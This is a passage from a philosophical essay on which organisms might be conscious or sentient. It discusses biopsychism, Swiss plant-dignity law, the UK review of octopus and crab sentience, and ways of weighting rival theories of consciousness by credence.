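The theory must also explain why a person seems to be one subject and not trillions. Reber and Baluška think each cell contributes to a "larger Gestalt" that the person experiences as a whole. They compare this to implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns, such as the rules of their native language, without being aware of it. Thompson is reminded of the philosopher Leibniz, who wrote that we hear the roar of the sea by hearing every wave, though we cannot pick out any single one.

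Leibniz's example, however, begins with a listener, whereas the question is how separate cells could together produce one. Levin's example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food is more useful. Cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no cell does both, so the memory that connects them belongs only to the whole rat. Signals between cells make this possible, and they may also help explain how a rat comes to have one point of view. If they do, the network explains the rat's experience, and it is unclear what the consciousness of each cell adds.

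A piece cut from the slime mould *Physarum* becomes an independent individual within minutes, and two slime moulds can fuse into one. If slime moulds have experiences, one subject can apparently become two and then one again in an afternoon. This is strange but not impossible, and it would be a problem only for the view that subjects must be permanent and easy to count.

### From value to feeling

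Thompson's argument is more careful than Reber and Baluška's. It concerns "biopsychism", a name that comes from the biologist Ernst Haeckel, who used it in 1892. Thompson tests only half of this view, the claim that every organism is sentient, and leaves open whether a machine could be. By "sentient" he means able to have feelings, whether pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral.

Thompson starts from what makes something alive. A bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together. If this cycle stops, the bacterium falls apart, so it must keep adjusting to its surroundings, for example by swimming towards food and away from poison. A stone does nothing to keep itself in existence. Food is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. Thompson calls the bacterium's activity "sense-making" because its surroundings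 have significance for it based on how they affect its survival.

An argument for biopsychism could continue as follows:

1. Every living thing makes sense of its surroundings in this way.
2. Sense-making requires being attracted to some things and repelled by others, with feelings to match.
3. Therefore every living thing has feelings.

Thompson finds the second step incomplete. Responding to what is good for oneself differs from feeling good, so the step is not true by definition. Feeling might still be the best explanation of what bacteria do, but their behaviour seems explicable without it. A bacterium swims in a straight line while the concentration of food is rising and tumbles in a random direction when it falls. This is enough to take it towards the food, whether or not it feels anything.

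Several of the writers Thompson discusses pass over this gap. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that an organism's constant need to rebuild itself gives it a concern for its own existence. This fairly describes how organisms work, but an organism need not feel such a concern. The biologist Francisco Varela said in 1987 that an amoeba is sentient in the sense that it shows what it "likes", but that it is not conscious of pleasure or pain. Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote that "every autopoietic [self-producing] cell is conscious". Thompson replies that if "conscious" means only responsive, the question of feeling remains, and if it means feeling, they have stated a conviction without arguing for it.

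Thompson says that the immune system and insect colonies may also maintain themselves in the way his argument describes, but people do not usually think of either as a single sentient being. If all organisms are sentient, something more than self-maintenance must make them so.

Thompson has also argued from Jonas's saying that "life can be known only by life". Physics and chemistry alone would describe a bacterium as molecules in motion. Thompson argues that we can recognise it as a living thing with purposes only because we know from our own experience what being alive is like, and that this experience includes feeling. Understanding anything as alive would then involve attributing feeling to it. He accepts that this does not answer scientific questions, such as whether bacteria sense their own movement. Even as philosophy, the argument may not show that all life feels, because a person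 might need feelings to understand what hunger is, but the bacterium she is studying could still lack them.

### Is the case for animals any stronger?

Thompson once suggested that sentience requires a nervous system, but he now finds his reasons unconvincing and does not conclude that only animals are sentient. For example, bacteria, amoebae and plants produce electrical signals, as neurons do. Like Andrews, he thinks researchers are caught in a circle, because they need a theory to identify conscious organisms but need to identify conscious organisms to build a theory.

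Ginsburg and Jablonka object that Reber's treatment of a cell's response to stress as a feeling is "an axiom, not an argument". Thompson answers that scientists may reasonably start from an axiom if it leads them to new models and experiments. That is a fair test, but biopsychism has not yet done well on it. Researchers could design the experiments on quinine, fusion and mazes by assuming only that cells store information and respond to it, and none of the results depends on whether the cells feel anything.

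People's impressions seem to strongly influence their views on whether simple organisms are sentient. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks sentience comes in degrees, wrote that when one looks at what bacteria do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson readily sees feeling there, and recalls that films of bacteria Margulis showed him changed how he saw life. Neither impression is much evidence, because people also see intentions in animated triangles.

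Thompson is right that neither side has proved its case, but two unproved claims can differ greatly in probability. The argument that rats feel starts from the fact that their brains have many of the same parts as ours, and that they can learn in ways that seem to require awareness in people. For bacteria, the evidence is mainly that they approach what helps them and avoid what harms them. A rat's spinal cord can also learn to avoid harm after being cut off from the brain, and few people think it feels anything.

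## Laws and declarations that had to draw a line

Governments have to decide how people may treat crabs, fish and wheat before anyone knows which of them feel anything. Switzerland's constitution protects the dignity of all living beings, whether or not they have experiences. The United Kingdom instead lists the animals it recognises as sentient.

### The dignity of plants in Switzerland

In 1992 Swiss voters added an article on gene technology to their constitution. The English text from the Swiss Confederation (1999) requires the government to "take account of the dignity of living beings" when it makes laws on genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. According to *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity*, the article's main purpose was to limit the exploitation of genetic material, not to protect animals.

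Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology*, genetic modification violates an organism's dignity if it substantially harms "species-specific properties, functions or habits" without an overriding reason. Officials must judge each case separately and take account of the difference between animals and plants. The clause covers only animals and plants, not fungi or bacteria.

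The Swiss government asked its Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) what dignity means for plants. The committee answered in April 2008 with *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*. Its members first compared their intuitions about examples, but their intuitions differed too much, so they worked through a decision tree and recorded how they divided at each step.

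Just under half of the members doubted that plants are sentient. A small group thought plants probably are. A group of the same size thought nobody could answer the question with current knowledge, and the smallest group thought nobody ever could. Most members would not rule out sentience in plants and considered the possibility morally relevant.

A clear majority of them, however, held that plants count morally for their own sake because they are alive. This position, called biocentrism, does not require plants to be sentient or conscious in any sense. One small minority thought only sentient beings count, and another thought only beings capable of reason do. A clear majority also held that people can harm an organism that feels nothing, because a plant can still grow and reproduce well or badly. Thompson similarly distinguishes what is good for a bacterium from what feels good to it.

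The committee also had to decide which unit counts. Most members chose the individual plant, and a smaller majority also included networks of plants. Nobody thought that a part able to survive on its own, such as a cutting, counts for its own sake while it is still part of a larger plant. An oak therefore counts as one individual, however many growing tips it has.

All the members agreed that harming plants arbitrarily is impermissible. Their example was a farmer who mows grass for his animals and then, on his way home, cuts the heads off wild flowers for no rational reason. They disagreed about why this is wrong. Most thought the farmer does something bad to the flowers, while a minority thought his action only reveals a bad attitude.

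Most members accepted genetic modification as long as the plants could still reproduce and adapt. They also accepted any use of plants that serves human self-preservation, as long as it is appropriate and cautious. They thought that using a plant requires less justification than using a vertebrate. A slight majority was willing to consider an absolute ban on using plants in ways that destroy their ability to reproduce and adapt.

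### What Swiss researchers had to do

A 2008 *Nature* article, quoted in First Things' *Plant Dignity*, reported that everyone who applied for a grant in plant biotechnology had to explain how far they had considered plant dignity. Beat Keller, a plant biologist in Zurich, complained that scientists did not know what the term meant. *Beleidigung der Pflanzenwürde* (Peiser, 2008) reports that even Markus Schefer, a constitutional lawyer on the committee, had at first wondered why it was discussing the subject at all. A writer for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics thought the committee's guidelines had added to the confusion.

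Keller wanted to grow genetically modified wheat in a field. According to a newspaper report quoted in CEI's *The Swiss are Nuts … About Plants’ Rights, Anyway*, he had to argue that the trial respected the plants' dignity, and he received permission. His institute applied for another wheat trial in 2020, which the federal environment office (BAFU) approved in its *Verfügung vom 29. März 2021*. The dignity clause gave researchers extra work but did not stop these trials.

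In *‘Dignity’ and Biotechnology*, the legal scholar James Toomey (2018) blames the constitutional idea of dignity for the complete absence of genetically modified organisms from Swiss agriculture. The country's moratorium on such organisms, which runs until 2030 according to the Swiss bishops' conference (Schweizer Bischofskonferenz, 2025), is a more direct obstacle.

Toomey also objects that the clause writes one disputed view of nature into the constitution, as if the state had adopted a religion. In his reading, the clause treats nature as good and human interference as bad. That reading fits poorly with the committee's conclusions, because most members accepted genetic modification within limits. But his wider objection still applies, since people who think plants have no moral standing must follow the law too. The idea of dignity is also likely to last, since a 2025 draft law on plants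 from newer breeding methods, which the dairy farmers' association SMP (2025) reproduces, still lists respect for the dignity of living beings among its aims.

The idea of dignity has had clearer effects for animals. Toomey reports that Switzerland banned boiling live lobsters in 2018 as an offence against their dignity. Under Swiss law, treatment can count as a harm even if the animal does not suffer. *How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy* lists humiliation and major interference with an animal's appearance among the harms to dignity that the law recognises.

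### Eight criteria for octopuses and crabs

The British government commissioned a review from a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, when it was considering whether to extend animal welfare law to cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps). *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies. It defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, whether or not the animal can reflect on them.

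They looked for evidence that an animal meets eight criteria:

1. It has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to damage or to things likely to cause it.
2. It has brain regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to these regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or its own brain chemicals change its response to harm, as they would if they reduced pain.
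5. It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a common scale.
6. It protects injuries, for example by guarding or rubbing the damaged place.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics.

None of these criteria requires an animal to pass a mirror test or have a concept of itself. The sixth comes closest, because an animal that tends a wound probably represents where on its body the wound is, which would be a simple bodily self-model. Birch and colleagues also designed the behavioural criteria so that an organism without a central nervous system could not meet them, which rules out plants and fungi.

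No single criterion is meant to be decisive. A severed octopus arm still pulls away from a pinch, so having nociceptors is weak evidence of feeling. In a more informative 2021 experiment, Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid, recorded continuing activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain, and stopped it with a local anaesthetic.

For each group of animals, the team rated its confidence that the group meets each criterion, on a six-step scale from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means the team is convinced but some doubt remains. "Low" means only that there is little evidence either way. The team then counted the criteria rated high or very high. It classed the evidence of sentience as very strong for seven or eight criteria, strong for five or six, substantial for three or four, and "some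 evidence" for two. For one or none, it classed sentience as unknown or unlikely.

| Group | Criteria rated high or very high | Evidence under the grading scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
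| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, such as king prawns | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

Birch and colleagues describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as substantial, but their ratings support only the lower grade. They also count every criterion equally in the totals, although they consider the eighth especially convincing and the first weak. Only octopuses met the eighth with high confidence.

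No group clearly failed any criterion. Low totals mostly reflect a lack of research, so the team recommended protecting all cephalopods (about 750 species) and all decapods (about 15,000). It noted that the law already protects every mammal, although much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. This is a good argument for including spiny lobsters, which are probably much like the lobsters researchers have studied. The argument is weaker for nautiluses and king prawns, because the team had little evidence that either has brain regions that combine the senses.

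### What the 2022 Act requires

The UK government first left cephalopods and decapods out of its bill on animal sentience. It then proposed an amendment to include them, which the House of Lords accepted, according to UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022). UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) defines "animal" as any vertebrate except a human, any cephalopod and any decapod.

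The Act requires ministers to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may examine government policies and report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to the ways a policy could harm animals' welfare. Ministers must respond to Parliament within three months but do not have to follow the committee's advice, which must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

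The Act creates no offences, so it does not by itself ban boiling lobsters alive. Birch and colleagues had recommended banning the practice wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal is effectively stunned first. They cited measurements of intense nervous activity for 30 to 150 seconds after immersion.

The Act does not cover insects, spiders, snails or worms. Ministers can add any invertebrate if both Houses of Parliament approve, but adding plants or fungi would require a new Act.

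Older laws leave out even more. The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, published in January 2026, compares how they define "animal". The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates, while the law on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods. An octopus therefore has legal protection in a laboratory, but the main law against cruelty does not cover one in a home aquarium. Researchers can perform painful procedures on crabs without a licence or an ethical review. The law on zoos, by contrast, covers every multicellular organism except plants and fungi, so it would include sponges.

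The committee wants Parliament to use the 2022 definition in the main welfare laws. It calls the evidence for decapods and cephalopods strong, which overstates what the 2021 review found for most of them. The inconsistency between the laws is still hard to defend, because a crab's capacity for pain is the same under all of them.

### From Cambridge to New York

Scientists have also tried to influence such decisions through public declarations. A group of neuroscientists issued the first at a conference in Cambridge on 7 July 2012. *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness*, as reproduced by Prijatelji životinja, states that all mammals and birds, and "many other creatures, including octopuses", have the brain structures and processes that generate consciousness. This conclusion doesn't name fish or insects, although the neuroscientists write earlier that insects have nerve circuits for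 attentiveness, sleep and decision-making. Their wording is confident, but they assume that scientists know which parts of a brain matter, and researchers such as Key and Merker still disagree about this.

*The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Fenton, 2024) reports that forty scientists and philosophers launched a second declaration in New York on 19 April 2024. More than 200 scientists had signed it by the time Silene wrote *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. The signatories find "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds. For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least cephalopods, decapods and insects, they claim only "a realistic possibility" of it. They add that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal. Their declaration covers many more animals than the Cambridge group's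 conclusion, but its claim about most of them is weaker.

The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that people at the launch argued, sometimes heatedly, over whether to issue a statement at all. Some critics later asked how the signatories could speak of wide agreement when well-known researchers such as LeDoux are sceptical even about consciousness in rodents. LeDoux is a poor example, because he mainly denies other animals the self-knowing kind of consciousness, but the worry is reasonable, since signatures show only who was willing to sign. The critics also thought that scientists should settle such matters through peer review, without a media campaign.

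Others thought the declaration too timid. They objected that calls for more research encourage scientists to confine and hurt animals to find out whether they can suffer, and proposed presuming animals conscious until someone shows otherwise. Such research does hurt animals, as it did Crook's octopuses and the bumblebees at heated feeders. But lawmakers extended protection to crabs and octopuses partly because of experiments like these.

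The phrase "realistic possibility" also has no agreed threshold. Andrews would extend the presumption of consciousness to roundworms, while Klein and Barron would not. If the threshold is low enough, a plant could meet it. The lack of agreement matters little while officials only have to consider the risk, but much more if they have to pay for protection.

British law has not yet followed the declaration on insects. In its January 2026 report, the Animal Sentience Committee wrote that discussion of sentience in some insects and arachnids was gathering momentum, and asked for a clear process for reviewing the evidence.

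### How each definition would work in law

A law based on the broad definition of consciousness would cover about the same organisms as one that protects everything alive. Officials can easily tell that wheat is alive, but they would still have to decide what may be done to it. Because people have to eat, such a law would have to permit most uses of plants, so it would give each plant little protection. The Swiss committee's only unanimous rule protects wild flowers from pointless destruction. A stricter law could do people great harm by restricting farming, medicine and even hand washing, all of which kill living things.

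Officials have a clearer task when the law relies on evidence of sentience. Experts assess groups of animals, Parliament lists some of them, and inspectors only need to identify an animal as, say, a crab. The benefit to the animals depends on the duties attached to the list. The 2022 Act requires ministers to set up a committee and respond to it in writing, but it gives crabs no direct protection. Adding decapods to the law on experiments would do more, because researchers would need ethical approval. Birch and colleagues expect this to cause little delay, since some institutions already require it. The main weakness of a list is that it can exclude animals because nobody has studied them.

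A law that protected only animals with a reflective self-model would cost farmers and fishing companies little because it would cover so few animals, but officials have no accepted test for such a self-model. If they used the mirror test, they would have to protect the cleaner wrasse and exclude dogs. The law would then not entitle a dog with a broken leg to a painkiller, although few people doubt that the dog is in pain.

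## The criteria compared: which ones assume a human mind?

Whether a dog, a bee or a fungus counts as conscious depends heavily on the criterion people use. The table judges eight kinds of system by eight criteria. "Pass" means there is good evidence or wide agreement that the system meets the criterion. "Fail" means the evidence, or the criterion's own definition, counts against this. "Unknown" means nobody has good evidence either way. Several entries are judgements about mixed evidence, and some of the wrasse entries rely on research on other fish.

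| Criterion | Adult human | Newborn | Wrasse | Bee | Roundworm | Plant | Fungus | Single cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses, evaluates and responds (broad definition) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Separates what it causes from what happens to it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Models its moving body and its needs together (Klein and Barron) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
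| Unlimited associative learning (Ginsburg and Jablonka) | Pass | Unknown | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Learns new whole-body actions and maps its surroundings (Mallatt and colleagues) | Pass | Unknown | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Attention schema (Graziano) | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mark test (Gallup) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
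| Reflective self-model (Yudkowsky) | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Unknown | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The table leaves out for-me-ness because nobody could check for it without already knowing whether the system has experiences. It also leaves out the British review's eight criteria because they yield a grade of evidence rather than a pass or fail.

A roundworm gets "unknown" on the mark test because it cannot see a mirror. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same result for any test that researchers cannot apply to a system, so that the test does not change the estimate of whether the system is conscious.

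All eight criteria admit adult humans, and the bee fails none of them. Only the broad definition gives a plant, a fungus or a single cell a pass. The number of passes is a poor measure of how likely an organism is to be conscious. The wrasse has six and the newborn only three, yet few specialists would be more confident that the wrasse is conscious than that the newborn is. Some rows also overlap, since unlimited associative learning and the first of Mallatt and colleagues' requirements test almost the same ability.

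Some disagreements come from definitions. A plant counts as conscious in the broad sense because it senses and responds, but it has no attention schema in Graziano's sense, partly because he reserves "attention" for nervous systems. New evidence could change other entries, for example if it showed that peas learn by association, or that a fungus responds less to its own acid than to acid from a pipette.

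The roundworm is a harder case. Everyone can agree that it distinguishes its own carbon dioxide from carbon dioxide in its surroundings, and that nobody has found a common framework in which it compares its needs. Making that distinction might be enough for experience on Bennett and colleagues' account, but Klein and Barron consider it too little. Research on worms alone would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what experience depends on.

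Birch, who led the British review, agrees with Carruthers that some of these disputes may have no answer, because other animals may have only some of the properties that occur together in humans. He also argues that if experience is a physical property that nobody could identify just by thinking about the concept of experience, the moral status of many animals other than mammals is indeterminate.

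### Global workspace theory and the specificity problem

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later linked it to particular brain networks. The brain runs many processes at once, mostly separately. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of something when information about it enters a "workspace". The workspace combines information from the senses, emotions and memory, then broadcasts the result to systems for speaking, planning, reasoning and deciding. A driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger and remember it later. Information that stays in one system may affect what she does, but she is not conscious of it.

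The evidence comes from people. In one common method, called masking, experimenters flash a picture and follow it so quickly with another that people do not see the first. They compare brain activity when people report seeing a picture with activity when they do not see the same picture.

It is not obvious how to apply such a theory to a bee. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, notes that other systems are unlikely to match human architecture precisely, so a theorist has to decide how much of that architecture matters. He calls this the specificity problem. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, finds both a very general and a very specific answer in a single book by Dehaene, who wrote that "consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing" but also that the ability to report is a key feature of a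 conscious state.

If a workspace must supply every system that the human one supplies, including speech, a row for this criterion would have only one pass, for the adult human. If any sharing of information across a whole system is enough, every entry would be a pass, because calcium signals spread through plants and waves of contraction spread through slime moulds. *The specificity problem*, a blog post on Shevlin's paper, gives his example of computers that synchronise their clocks over a network. These computers share information across a system, but most people dismiss the idea that the network is conscious. The experiments on humans cannot show which version is correct, because humans satisfy both.

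A theorist could look for a version in between by asking which parts of the human workspace a creature could lack and still be conscious. Birch (2020) explains the difficulty in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. To find out whether speech or planning is dispensable, the theorist would have to know already which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what the theory was supposed to establish. The theorist could instead say that consciousness comes in degrees, so that a bee with a partial workspace is partly conscious, but would still have to work out how little of a workspace is enough for the faintest experience.

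Theories that require a self-model have the same problem. A higher-order theory such as Rosenthal's, read generously, might require only that an animal can tell which changes in its senses it caused itself, as a hoverfly can. A stricter reading might also require the ability to think about others' minds as well as its own.

In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner took the abstract reading to its limit by arguing that a network of a few neurons could meet the conditions stated by most theories of consciousness. They called this the small-network argument. To build a tiny workspace, for instance, someone could connect two sensors so that each inhibits the other, then send the stronger signal to a third cell that passes it back to both sensors and on to a motor. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, agree that every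 perspective on consciousness can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways.

Supporters of these theories usually reply that a real workspace does much more than this circuit. They then have to say which of the extra features matter, and the easiest ones to name are features of human brains. The blog post questions whether the argument reveals a problem at all, since several theories may be right to predict that the boundary of consciousness is blurry. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that a toy circuit might be a borderline case of consciousness.

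Some artificial agents learn how their own motor commands will change what they sense, which gives them a simple bodily self-model. Chandaria and colleagues also review recent experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2025 Chen and colleagues described patterns of activity inside these models that represent the character a model is presenting and affect its behaviour. In 2026 Beckmann and Butlin reported that editing stored versions of such patterns changes how a model describes itself. The same year, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into several models, and some could report that something was there and name the concept. Language models learn from human writing, so their descriptions of themselves are poor evidence of a self-model, but these experiments do not rely on the descriptions alone. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that current language models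 have a partial self-model within a conversation and none that lasts beyond it. Anyone who thinks that a self-model is sufficient for experience must either explain why this partial one is not enough or accept that the programs have experiences.

### Three methods, all starting from people

Researchers who follow what Birch calls a "theory-heavy" method first develop a complete theory of human consciousness and then apply it to animals. Besides the specificity problem, they face a trade-off. The best evidence comes from people who can report their experiences, and it supports demanding conditions for consciousness, such as a full human workspace, that no other animal meets. Less demanding conditions apply to more animals but have weaker support. For example, Merker's theory that the upper brainstem is enough for experience relies on evidence from children who cannot describe what they feel.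 It also has to explain blindsight, which occurs in people whose midbrains are intact.

A second method lists similarities between humans and other animals without choosing a theory. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that if an injury makes people and animals behave in much the same way, and pain causes the behaviour in people, we may infer that it does in the animals too. The inference fails only if we have reason to think the animals' behaviour has a different cause. But roundworms learn to avoid harmful things, and so do rat spinal cords cut off from the brain. To exclude the spinal cord but include fish, which have no cortex, Tye has to decide which differences matter. Birch points out that this decision needs a theory, and that Tye's case for disregarding the missing cortex relies on the same children as Merker's does.

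Birch prefers a third method, which he calls "theory-light". He assumes only that consciously perceiving something makes a cluster of mental abilities easier than perceiving it unconsciously does. He suggests three such abilities:

- **Learning across a gap in time.** People in Clark and Squire's blinking experiment managed this only if they had noticed the connection.
- **Quickly learning that a rule has reversed.** In 2018 Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted which side of a screen a target would appear on, then reversed the rule. People adapted within 100 trials only if they could consciously see the arrowheads.
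- **Linking different senses.** The sight of a speaker's lips normally changes which sound people hear. In one experiment this effect vanished when people could not consciously see the lips. A later study found learning between sight and hearing without awareness, though some participants may have heard part of the sound.

Bees have something like each of these abilities. Honeybees can associate an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learn how long the gap is. In a separate experiment, bumblebees learned to expect sugar after 6, 12 or 36 seconds. Bees also adjust quickly to reversals, such as when nectar moves from flowers of one colour to another. Bumblebees that had learned to find food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred a cross they could only see.

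A sceptic could say that bees do all of this without experience. In 2020, Birch proposed testing this by using masking on bees. If hiding a stimulus removed all three abilities at once but left simpler learning intact, as he expects it to in humans, the best explanation would be that bees normally perceive the stimulus consciously. Nobody had the necessary results at the time, and Birch did not take a side on whether bees are conscious.

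This is the most promising of the three methods for animals because it leads to specific experiments and does not depend on any one theory. It is less useful for a fungus. A mycelium responds over days or weeks, so it is hard to see what would count as hiding a stimulus from it. The method could also miss an animal whose only experience was a dull ache that did not help it learn.

### Markers that may not carry over

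Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, object to all markers of this kind. Experiments like Clark and Squire's compare conscious with unconscious processes in people, who are already conscious, but researchers use the results to make a different comparison, between conscious animals and animals that have no experience at all. Browning and Veit compare this to trying to learn what life is by comparing living animals with dead ones. Dead animals decompose, but it would be absurd to conclude that rocks are alive because they don't decompose.

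An ability that people can exercise only consciously might work without consciousness in another creature. Godfrey-Smith warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an ability doesn't depend on consciousness because people can exercise it with little awareness. People can drive home while barely noticing the road, but they may have needed consciousness to learn to drive.

Birch's masking test only partly answers this objection. It would show that bees process stimuli in two ways, and that the difference resembles the one between conscious and unconscious perception in people. A sceptic could still say that bees experience nothing in either case. Browning and Veit think that markers can apply to animals to some extent, because humans share ancestors, body chemistry and nerve structures with them. On this reasoning, confidence should be high for monkeys, lower for bees and much lower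 for plants.

### A starting point or a bias?

People have to start from human consciousness because only humans can describe their experiences. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that many frameworks still treat the human case as primary and all others as derived from it, which limits how far they can generalise.

Requiring speech or a cortex only because people have them would clearly be anthropocentric. Yudkowsky does offer a reason for requiring a reflective self-model, though it is incomplete. The mark test would be a poor requirement because it favours animals that, like people, pay attention to how they look. Klein and Barron's criterion and those of Mallatt and colleagues are less tied to humans, since bees meet them with very different brains, but these criteria favour organisms that move around.

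Anyone who claims that a bacterium enjoys sugar is reasoning from people, who enjoy sugar, and is extending the comparison much further than Klein and Barron do. This is true even if they start from the broad definition, which seems the least human-centred because every cell meets it.

A theory of consciousness that starts from the human case can still become less biased toward it. De Weerd refers to the philosopher Hasok Chang's account of how scientists improve measurements they cannot check against a known standard, by using imperfect theories and imperfect observations to correct each other. Evidence from humans can help remove human features from a theory. If a woman with a brain injury can no longer plan but still describes what she sees, planning is probably not necessary for experience. Reports of ego dissolution are a similar but weaker reason to drop a rich sense of self from the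 requirements. However, this process cannot remove every human feature, because anyone who gives a report still has whatever a person needs in order to report.

### Selfhood as one dimension of five

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, treat the self as one way in which conscious animals differ, and not as an entry requirement. They distinguish five dimensions:

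1. Perceptual richness is how finely an animal perceives things. It can vary between senses, so an elephant probably has richer experiences of smell than a person but less detailed experiences of sight.
2. Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's feelings distinguish good from bad.
3. Unity is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. Pigeons that learn a task with part of one eye's view often cannot do it with the same part of the other's.
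4. Temporality is how well it connects experiences over time. Scrub-jays that had learned that one room never contained breakfast stored food there in advance.
5. Selfhood is its awareness of itself as distinct from the world.

Selfhood comes in grades. The simplest is registering the difference between events inside and outside the body, which many animals may do. The next is awareness of one's body as a lasting object, which an animal probably needs in order to pass the mark test. The highest is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. Some apes come close to this. In one experiment, only apes that had learned from their own experience that a barrier was opaque could work out that others would not see through it.

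These dimensions give each species a profile instead of a rank, so it makes little sense to ask whether a person is more conscious than an octopus. A newborn could have strong feelings and very little selfhood. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies the scheme to crows and their relatives and finds that they stand out for temporality. It also finds little research on their selfhood and no settled way to assign precise scores.

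The scheme helps describe animals that people already accept as conscious, but it cannot show that a fungus is conscious, because a profile of its experiences would assume that it has some. Yudkowsky would also object that treating selfhood as optional assumes that he is wrong. Leonard Dung and Albert Newen later proposed ten dimensions, with strong and weak indicators. According to *All animals are conscious in their own way*, they also separate the question of which animals are conscious from that of what their experiences are like.

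### Weighing theories for a bee and a fungus

De Weerd responds to the specificity problem by proposing that theorists describe several versions of a theory, from the most human to the most abstract, rather than look for the one correct version. They then decide how strongly fitting each version would count as evidence that a system is conscious. In his illustration, a system with a full human workspace has a 0.9 probability of being conscious, and one with any simple network of neurons that shares information has a 0.2 probability.

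De Weerd also suggests considering several theories together. One way to do this is a weighted average, which both Shiller's and Chandaria's teams use. If *c* is a person's credence in a theory, meaning how strongly they believe it, and *p* is the probability that an organism is conscious if the theory is right, the overall probability is

*P* = *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + *c*₃*p*₃ + …

The numbers in this example are invented. The bee gets 0.4 for global workspace theory because it falls between the two extremes.

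| Theory | Credence (invented) | Bee (invented) | Fungus (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| A model of the moving body and its needs is enough | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A reflective self-model is necessary | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All living things feel | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall probability | | 0.54 | 0.12 |

For the bee, the calculation is 0.16 + 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.54. For the fungus, it is 0.02 + 0 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.12, and 0.10 of this comes from the small credence in biopsychism.

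In these examples, moving credence between theories changes the overall probability more than changing an organism's score on one theory by the same amount. If new evidence raised the bee's score for global workspace theory by 0.2, its overall probability would rise by 0.08, to 0.62. Moving 0.2 of credence from the body-model theory to the reflective one would lower it by 0.17, to 0.37. For the fungus, adding 0.2 to its workspace score raises the overall probability to 0.20, while moving 0.2 of credence from global workspace theory to biopsychism raises it to 0.31.

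In this example, the result depends more on the credences than on the scores. Changing a theory's score by *d* changes the result by *d* times the credence in that theory, which is at most 0.4 here. Moving *d* of credence from one theory to another changes the result by *d* times the difference between their scores, which can be as much as 1. Evidence can still matter if it changes a score enough. If someone discovered that a fungus represents its own body, and its score for the body-model theory rose from 0 to 0.5, its overall probability would rise to 0.27.

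How much weight each theory gets matters less when the theories agree about an organism. Chandaria and colleagues invented mostly good test results for a fly, which scored 0.91 when they weighted five kinds of theory equally and between 0.84 and 0.98 when they favoured different theories. Under the same changes, the score for language models ranged from 0.10 to 0.79 on an optimistic reading of the evidence.

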